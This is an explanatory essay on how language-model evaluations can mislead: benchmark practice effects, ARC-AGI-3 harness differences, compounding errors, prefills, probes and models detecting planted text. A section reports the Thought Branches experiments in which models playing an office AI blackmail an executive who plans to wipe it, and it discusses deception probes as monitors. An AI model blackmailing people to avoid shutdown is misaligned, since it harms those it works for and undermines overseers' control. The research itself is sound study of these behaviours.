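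Models can also fail tests because of other removable obstacles. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 152 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. It judged that 68 failures showed real limits of the model, 78 were spurious errors that seemed easy to fix with general improvements to elicitation, and 6 involved trade-offs. These are judgements about which fixes would probably work, and some failures that look easy to fix may persist when someone tries.

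### Giving every model the same preparation

Models can differ widely in how much their training prepared them for a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this preparation from cheating, where a model is trained on the test data and so has seen the questions. They call the preparation "training on the test task", which means that developers used their knowledge of the test to shape training, for instance by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or by choosing data that improved benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

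To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

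A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above r when log C reaches c_e, and α sets how quickly it rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The last term is noise.

The newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved much more, as we'd expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

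That pattern alone does not prove that practice caused the leads, so they also tried to create one deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models on the practice material and compared them with the unmodified older models. The fine-tuned copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead again disappeared after they fine-tuned both groups further on the same material.

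The question format provides another check. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model sees all the options and picks one. In what the paper calls a cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator takes as its answer the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The table shows the newer models' lead in each format before any shared practice. ARC Challenge contains school-level questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below. HellaSwag tests common sense.

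| Test | Lead in multiple-choice format | Lead in cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant |
| ARC Challenge | 12 points | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | 11 points | Not significant |

The newer models' lead more likely came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions than from knowing more, which should have put them ahead in both formats. Memorised test items don't explain the pattern well either, because the content was the same in both formats.

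Giving every model practice before the test applies ecological evaluation to comparisons between models. It measures how well they do after practice, which is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model anyway. The method requires suitable practice data and a way to train every model, which outsiders may not have for closed models. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it doesn't measure how well models do without further training. A buyer who wants to use a model as it comes may be happy to pay for one that has already had more practice, an advantage this method removes.

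The results also bear on the prediction in nost's essay that models improve gradually as they grow and almost never acquire a skill suddenly. The prediction was wrong about benchmark scores. The November 2021 note already mentioned early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which performance on two tasks jumped at around 100 billion weights. A later reader added that PaLM, a Google model with more than 500 billion weights, seemed to show jumps on about a quarter of BIG-Bench tasks.

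Some jumps in scores nevertheless depend on how researchers test the models. On MMLU, accuracy first rose above chance at about 10²² training operations. When models first trained on 64,000 practice examples, the rise came at about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as many. Scores also rose more smoothly in a cloze format, which tests how likely the model finds each answer's text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not examine the BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, so we can't assume that practice would smooth those jumps too.

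### One model, two harnesses

Newer benchmarks test agents over hundreds of steps, so the harness matters more. The harness is the software around the model that decides what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows how much a harness can change a score.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. Each turn shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player picks an action. The prompt tells every model that it is playing a game and should win, but nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers left this out on purpose, because they want to measure how well a player works out an unfamiliar task. For a completed level, the basic score compares h, the number of actions that a typical successful person needed, with a, the number that the model took:

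$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The full formula also limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person and gives later levels more weight.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. The foundation had paid researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then test them on other games. On a variant of one game, such a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the grid and send valid moves, but a harness that helped on one game did not help on the other. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes harnesses built for the benchmark from its official scores, because results with them partly measure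 the intelligence of the people who built them, and carefully tuned prompts raise the same problem.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) argues that the official harness held OpenAI's models back. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI. The model could see recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

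OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that kept the model's reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and the official leaderboard excludes results on the public games. But its argument about distributions is serious. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning is off distribution for them in both the training and deployment senses.

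In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

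| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and even the run with no reasoning scored 34 points higher than the best Standard run. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be chance. Among games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

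ARC Prize reports scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the games. It tests how the models compare when each has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

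There is a strong case for using the Standard score to compare models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% with the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including some of TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. In that comparison, the gain from the new harness is wrongly attributed to the new model.

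An identical interface can still favour some models over others. A model trained to write good notes to itself may lose little when the harness discards its reasoning, while a model trained to rely on that reasoning may lose a lot. The Standard score therefore measures both skill at the games and the ability to cope with limited memory. The Provider Adapter score is a better measure of whether Astra can solve the games. The adapter's features contain no strategies for particular games, and according to TNW any developer can use them. To compare companies this way, we'd need results for each company's models with its own memory features.

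The Provider Adapter is closer to how ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage long tasks. But people rarely use those products to play unlabelled puzzle games, so neither score estimates how often Astra fails when people use it. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real tasks. It does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

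Astra's results do contradict another forecast in nost's essay, that larger language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in games it had never seen. The forecast is more accurate for pretraining alone. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models that don't reason before answering still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest puzzles in the series. But nost's forecast was about future language models in general, and nost did not anticipate how much developers would gain by training them to reason.

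### What fixed benchmarks do well

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and the ARC Prize Foundation respond to unequal preparation in opposite ways. The researchers assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent practice, so they argue that evaluators should give every model plenty of it. They compare the problem to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The foundation tries to keep practice close to zero by hiding most of its games and making the hidden ones different from the public ones.

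Keeping a test unfamiliar is difficult. When tested on an earlier ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers in the grid to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. Keeping the tasks secret is still worthwhile when the aim is to measure how a model handles something new, because practising on them would make them familiar.

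Fixed items also make comparisons more precise. Let â and b̂ be two models' measured accuracies. The variance of the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a - \hat b) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat a) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a, \hat b)$$

When two models answer the same questions, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are positively correlated and the difference between them is less noisy. Suppose one model gets 70% of 400 questions right and the other 66%. If each had answered a separate random set, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 3.3 points, too large to rule out chance. If they had answered the same questions and exactly one model was right on 10% of them, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. A sample of each model's own conversations doesn't offer this advantage, because the users and their requests differ.

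An independent tester with a published procedure also makes it harder to choose test conditions after seeing the results. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of the games, and its policy bars sponsors from editing or delaying results. Scores that companies publish themselves can be less stable. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page for Astra after publication, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that models and test settings often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

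Fixed tests are also the best way to find out what else affects a score. Reynolds and McDonell could measure the effect of a prompt's format because they used the same French sentences each time. When the foundation switched harnesses, it kept the model, the games and the scoring rule the same, so we can attribute most of the 36-point gain at maximum effort to how the harness handled Astra's memory.

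## How does text a model writes differ from text it is handed?

Evaluators can measure how well a model predicts text that someone else supplied, or they can let it write and judge the result. The two results can differ, because a model that writes has to continue from its own mistakes. Evaluators can also supply text that is presented as the model's own but that it would almost never write, and the model may then behave differently than usual.

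### Scoring a text and writing one

Taking logarithms turns the product of a text's next-token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

To score a model on human text, an evaluator gives it the real preceding tokens at every step, even where the model would have chosen different ones. Developers use this method, called teacher forcing, throughout pretraining. Suppose a text reads "She was born in 1952" and the model's best guess after "in" is "Paris". The model scores badly on that token, but it makes its next prediction from the text with "1952" in place. When the model writes the text itself, "Paris" stays in the context and affects every later prediction.

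Teacher forcing measures a model's errors in contexts that people wrote, while free writing puts the model in contexts it wrote itself. Exposure bias is the problem that arises when a model trains only on human contexts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace its formal statement to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues, who warned that small errors can compound once a model conditions on its own output. A model that matched human probabilities exactly in every context would not have this problem, because its writing would be statistically the same as ours. Real models only approximate those probabilities, and they have the least training data for contexts that people seldom write.

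### How small errors add up

Robotics researchers studied the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the learner's errors can compound, so that the total error grows with the square of the task's length. For example, a program that copies a good driver sees mostly the middle of the road. A small steering error takes it towards the edge, where the expert never drove, so it has no examples of how to get back.

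Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

J is the expected total cost over T steps, π is the learner and π* is the expert. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert reaches. The chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once in T steps is at most Tε. A departure adds at most T to the total cost, so the expected added cost is at most T²ε.

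Some tasks really do get this bad. Ross and colleagues cite a formula for one example of sequence prediction. It fits a sequence of two symbols in which each correct symbol depends on the one before, so a slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip happens to put things right. With a 1% error rate, the formula gives these expected numbers of mistakes:

| Length of sequence | Given the correct previous symbol | Continuing from its own output |
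|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, while the expert records its own choice of action for each situation the program reaches. The program trains on the old and new records together, and the cycle repeats. They tested this on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and recognising handwritten words.

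For a learner with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, and the cost then grows with the square of T again.

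DAgger's guarantee also requires about T rounds of training and an expert who can label any situation the learner gets into. Under the guarantee, at least one of the programs trained along the way will do well, but only as well as the best available program could do on all the situations collected. The simplest version assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of large neural networks don't have that shape, so the theorem does not strictly apply to language models.

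The comparison is still useful if we treat the context as the situation and the next token as the action. Nobody can label the correct next token for every context a language model creates. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels, and it trains the model on contexts the model reaches itself. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a treatment for exposure bias as early as 2015, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025).

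### Is every long text doomed?

A popular argument applies compounding error directly to text. If each token has a 1% chance of leaving the set of acceptable texts and there is no way back, the share of texts still intact after 100 tokens is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each token, the chance that it writes 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

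The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, given an accuracy of p at each step:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error. Raising that accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, gives it the same chance on a task ten times as long, at 693 steps.

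Both calculations assume that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. In practice, errors may cluster. If the model misunderstands the request in 10% of texts and has a 10% error rate per token in those, but makes no errors in the rest, the average rate is still 1%, yet 90% of texts are intact at any length. The model may also recover from errors. With a constant 1% error rate and a 20% chance of recovering at each token, about 95% of texts will be acceptable at token 100, although 63% will have gone wrong at some point. Recovery helps much more in a mathematical proof, where a later line can fix an earlier one, than it does for an agent that has already deleted a file.

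Arbuzov and colleagues propose separate error rates for two kinds of token:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Some tokens in a text are "key" tokens that depend on distant context or outside knowledge, such as a factual claim. The rest follow from grammar and nearby words and are rarely wrong. Distinguishing the two kinds does not by itself raise the estimated share of texts without errors. If 9 of 100 tokens are key, with an 11% error rate, and the others have a 0.01% error rate, the average is again about 1% and only 35% of texts have no errors. The distinction does raise the estimate for longer texts if key tokens make up a smaller share of them. At 1,000 tokens, about 32% of texts have no errors if there are still only 9 key tokens, and 3% if the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the length.

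The evidence for that condition is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key, and describe the proportion as "small and stable". But if the proportion is stable, the number of key tokens would grow in proportion to length, which brings back the exponential decline. They acknowledge that they inferred their curves from other people's results and that nobody has measured all the quantities on one benchmark.

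To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

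To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy dropped further as they planted more errors. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a clean history, but planted errors made them worse too. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record of wrong answers with more wrong answers. But the planted errors were supplied text, so a model's own mistakes may not have exactly the same effect.

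*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes such a process with a simple approximation. If every step has a failure rate q̄ when the context is clean, and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise later rates, then the failure rate at step t is

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$$

With a clean rate of 0.1% and c equal to 0.03, the rate at step 100 is about 1.9%. The paper does not fit these numbers to any model, and the formula breaks down as the rates approach one. In the 37% calculation, self-conditioning would raise the number of errors in texts that contain any, but it would not change the share of texts with no errors, because the extra errors only begin after the first one.

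Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also work on each turn afresh, without referring back to earlier answers in their reasoning. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason, so the missing history probably explains at least part of the improvement. Asking models to check their answers did not fully remove the problem.

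In a separate test, GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If each addition had taken one token, with a fixed 1% error rate and no correction, the chance of getting the whole sum right would have been less than one in a billion. LeCun's argument therefore fails as a general forecast, although errors still compound in models that copy their own mistakes or can't undo them.

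### Would the model have written it?

Evaluators often prefill the opening of an answer and let the model continue. A prefill can show what the model does in a state that it would seldom reach by itself. To find out how often the behaviour occurs in use, we also need to know how often the model would write that opening. For an opening o and a behaviour B,

$$P(o \text{ and } B) = p(o)\,P(B \mid o)$$

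If a model gives a harmful answer 80% of the time after a supplied opening, but writes that opening itself only once in a million answers, the opening leads to fewer than one harmful answer per million when the model writes the whole answer. The 80% figure still matters if attackers can prefill the opening. When evaluators replay conversations whose earlier turns came from an older model, there is a similar mismatch between the supplied text and what the model being tested would write.

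A text's log-probability under the model measures how unlikely the model would be to write it. Suppose a person writes a 20-token opening with an average surprise (negative log-probability) of 2 nats per token. The model would write exactly those words with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. If the model's own openings of that length average 0.3 nats per token, a typical one has a probability of e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. Even the model's own text is unlikely to appear word for word, so the raw probability means little by itself. A fair comparison uses many samples of similar length that the model wrote in answer to the same prompt.

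G. and Lindsey use a version of this comparison for single tokens. When a model samples from its own probabilities at temperature one, the average surprise of the next token equals the entropy. They therefore define relative excess surprise as

$$\frac{S - H}{H}$$

where S is the surprise of the token that actually appears and H is the entropy just before it. In Llama-3.1-70B, they appended tokens that ranged from the most likely to the quite unlikely, and measured the entropy at the next position. The more surprising the token, the more uncertain the model became about what came next. Artificially shifting the model's internal representation of surprise also shifted its uncertainty. An unlikely prefill can therefore change the state from which the model continues, as well as the words on the page.

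Whether text is natural for a model can depend on the context. G. and Lindsey took openings from the model's own answers to specific requests, such as "Haggis is" from its answer to a request to describe haggis. They then placed each opening after a vaguer request, such as one to think of a food. In all eight subject areas they tested, the chat model's continuations had higher entropy after the vague request than after the specific one. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down an open question.

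Log-probability can mislead because it applies to an exact wording, while evaluators usually care about meaning. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time and spreads its refusals evenly over 10,000 wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.003%. Sampling answers and counting the refusals would give the right rate. Temperature and other sampling settings also change how often a text appears, so the calculation has to use the settings the model will run with.

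For models that reason first, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x depends on all the lines of reasoning z that could lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

If a model normally reasons before answering, scoring the answer directly after the prompt measures its probability in a situation that may never occur in use. Evaluators can estimate the answer's total probability over all lines of reasoning by sampling many of them from the model and averaging the probability of the answer after each.

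A high probability doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because models also give high probabilities to memorised passages and loops of repeated phrases. Probability is also an unreliable guide to how natural a text is. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested this with an artificial language, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences. They trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as a language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained other models on a million samples of that language. These models underestimated the probability of new samples, especially rare sentences, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

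These models were small, and the distortion may be weaker in today's models. The result also concerns how well a model's probabilities match a language. Those probabilities are correct by definition for the narrower question of how likely the model is to write a particular string.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

To learn which steps in a model's reasoning affect its decision, experimenters often edit the reasoning by hand. If an edit changes nothing, the idea it introduced may not affect the decision, or the new sentence may have fitted so badly that the model carried on as before. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Thought Branches* by comparing edits with sentences the model produced itself.

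The experimenters used a fictional office scenario in which an AI system called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Four open models played Alex, and the experimenters collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each model. They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as an ethical concern or a doubt, at the five points where resampling had the largest effect. They repeated the comparison in a scenario about whistleblowing.

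The inserted sentences came from people, other models, or the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the resampled version, the experimenters had the model generate many continuations from the same point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. The table describes the text just after each insertion.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifts | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifts |
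|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from outside, but they shifted its plan only slightly more often. The gap was larger in its final decisions, where edits from outside mostly had effects near zero, while resampled sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. Some of this gap may come from differences in what the sentences said, because an automatic similarity measure can't guarantee that a resampled doubt is exactly as strong as a handwritten one.

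After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and then measured how much the final decision had changed. Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The stated motive did little to produce the blackmail, although someone who read one line of the reasoning could easily conclude that the model was trying to save itself. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding, since a motive could also operate without appearing in the written reasoning.

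A single foreign sentence usually did not bias the model's conclusion in the blackmail scenario, but a longer, connected passage of supplied reasoning can have a large effect. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and moved it, one sentence at a time, into a prompt that had no hint. The model became steadily more likely to give the wrong answer as the transplanted passage grew longer.

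Resampling takes a lot of computation. The blackmail experiments used 100 continuations for every sentence, and a meaning that the model rarely expresses would need many more. Handwritten edits are still useful for exploring states that the model almost never enters, but a weak response to such an edit is poor evidence that the idea has no influence.

### Probes trained on supplied text

Some safety tools read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is false. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and supplied text is much easier to label than a model's own writing. But a probe trained on supplied text may fail on text the model writes itself.

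G. and Lindsey compared how a chat model represents surprise and uncertainty when it reads a conversation containing its own answers and when those answers are replaced with another model's. The representations pointed in almost unrelated directions in the two cases, although the model and the format were the same. A probe for surprise trained on one kind of conversation would probably be inaccurate on the other. Representations of other things, such as deception or factual error, might carry over better.

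Studies that train a probe on supplied text and test it on text the same model wrote are hard to find. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) comes closest. It compares 22 methods of detecting hallucinations (confident false statements) across six collections of text. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

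Four of the collections put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a method that only compared the wording of the answers scored 0.98 without looking inside the model, so a probe with a similar score there may have learned about wording too. In the other two collections, models wrote the answers freely, and people or another program judged them afterwards. Most methods' scores then fell close to 0.5. Two probes trained on labelled examples still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

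These results show that collections of supplied answers can make detectors look much better than they are. They don't show whether probes transfer to a model's own writing, because the freely written answers came from public collections and apparently weren't written by the models under study. The successful probes were also trained and tested on different parts of the same collection.

Probes can also perform worse when the text differs in other ways from their training examples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that, on long text, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long text and tested on short answers lost less than 0.05. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of instructions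 used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in the performance of deception probes. Anyone monitoring a model's own output should therefore test the probe on samples of that output, labelled after the model has written them.

### Do models notice text that is not theirs?

If a model can tell that someone has edited its earlier words, a prefilled test may produce different behaviour from the situation it imitates. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured this with harmless preferences, because a model might reject a harmful prefill just because it is harmful. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, asked each in seven wordings, and kept those that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning,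 the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

The experimenters measured detection, which is whether the model says, when asked afterwards, that someone else wrote the text. They also measured resistance, which is whether its final choice departs from the option the planted text supports, even if it reports nothing unusual. When the planted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never claimed that someone else had written untouched text. It resisted 48.6% of the time when the planted text was in its reasoning. Stronger prompting raised detection of text planted in its reasoning to 95%, so the lower figures partly reflect how the experimenters asked.

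Across the eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. When text was planted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting it in 25% of trials and detected it without resisting in 11%. When another model reworded the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. A model can return to its usual answer because it strongly favours that answer, so resistance alone is not evidence that it recognised foreign text.

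G. and Lindsey found a similar separation inside Llama-3.1-70B. They had the model answer a vague request and then report whether someone had prefilled the opening of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the model's stored activations for the request with those from a specific request that matched the opening. In four of five subject areas, the probability of reporting a prefill fell from at least 56% to below 1%. The reverse change made the model report prefills in its own untouched answers. The model apparently compared the opening with what it had been about to say. This comparison did not use the internal representation of surprise that affects entropy, so a model's uncertainty and its explicit report can give different indications of whether it wrote a text.

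Realistic transcripts contain more accidental clues. In a test that had models continue a record of seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the planted transcripts. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts that the model had written itself, so they could not measure false alarms. On transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had inserted by mistake, and removing them changed the results substantially. High detection scores may therefore reflect a flaw in the test materials rather than a general ability to recognise authorship.

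To control for these clues, the experimenters took 2,772 items from existing conversations and replaced some of the assistant's turns. When asked directly, several of the 14 models could tell original turns from replaced ones better than chance, and Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80. When asked only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Evaluators can't assume a prefill worked as intended just because the model didn't mention it, since Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the planted text.

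## What does a model write when it is given no topic?

When a prompt gives no topic, families of models differ sharply in what they write about. These differences probably depend a good deal on training. It is less clear that they reflect how a chat model normally behaves, because the largest study also removed the chat template, and OpenAI warns that its open models do not work correctly without their chat template.

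### Starting from an empty prompt

Developers join documents for pretraining and usually put a special token between them. If a base model receives only that token, it has to start a new document. At temperature one, a model that had learned its training data perfectly would produce each kind of document about as often as it appeared in the data. An empty prompt is therefore on distribution for a base model in the training sense.

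In 2023, an AI researcher informally tested what models in OpenAI's API wrote when given no topic, hoping to learn about their undisclosed training data. At temperature zero, four of the models wrote almost the same Java file, although OpenAI marketed two of them mainly for ordinary language. The researcher suspected that they shared a base model or some fine-tuning data. Two older models tended to write news agency stories and film reviews.

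A second round in 2024 covered open models. The base version of Llama 3 8B wrote an arithmetic question with multiple-choice answers, which suggested that Meta had added exam-like material to its pretraining data. Other outputs were less informative. JetMoE's developers say they added curated data late in pretraining, but their model began writing an ordinary C program. OpenHermes, fine-tuned on a large public set of instructions, code and mathematics, explained how to build a birdhouse. Google's Gemma only repeated the starting token. The researcher concluded that an empty prompt gives an easy first look at training data but is far from infallible.

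One reason is that temperature zero produces a single text, which may not be the most likely one. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and "Question" 40% of the time. If "The" leads to ten equally likely texts, each has a probability of 6%. If "Question" leads to one text 90% of the time, that text has a probability of 36%. At temperature zero the model still starts with "The" and produces one of the 6% texts. Taking many samples at higher temperatures, as the researcher recommended, avoids relying on a single text.

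### Thirty-six openings and 256,000 texts

Kwon and Zou took many samples, but they tested chat and reasoning models instead of base models, and they used short openings instead of an empty prompt. They wrote 36 openings, six in each of six styles: conversational phrases ("Actually,"), introductions to reasoning ("Let's break this down."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), the beginnings of articles ("This article presents") and punctuation alone.

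Sixteen open models continued these openings without a chat template: two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, two DeepSeek models, five Llama models and seven Qwen models. Each wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p setting limits each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so the results leave out some of the rarer directions a text could have taken.

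GPT-OSS-120B then gave each text a broad category and a narrower one. Kwon and Zou excluded the 3.8% of texts that it could not label. The rest covered a wide range, including cooking, archaeology and fashion, but the families favoured different subjects:

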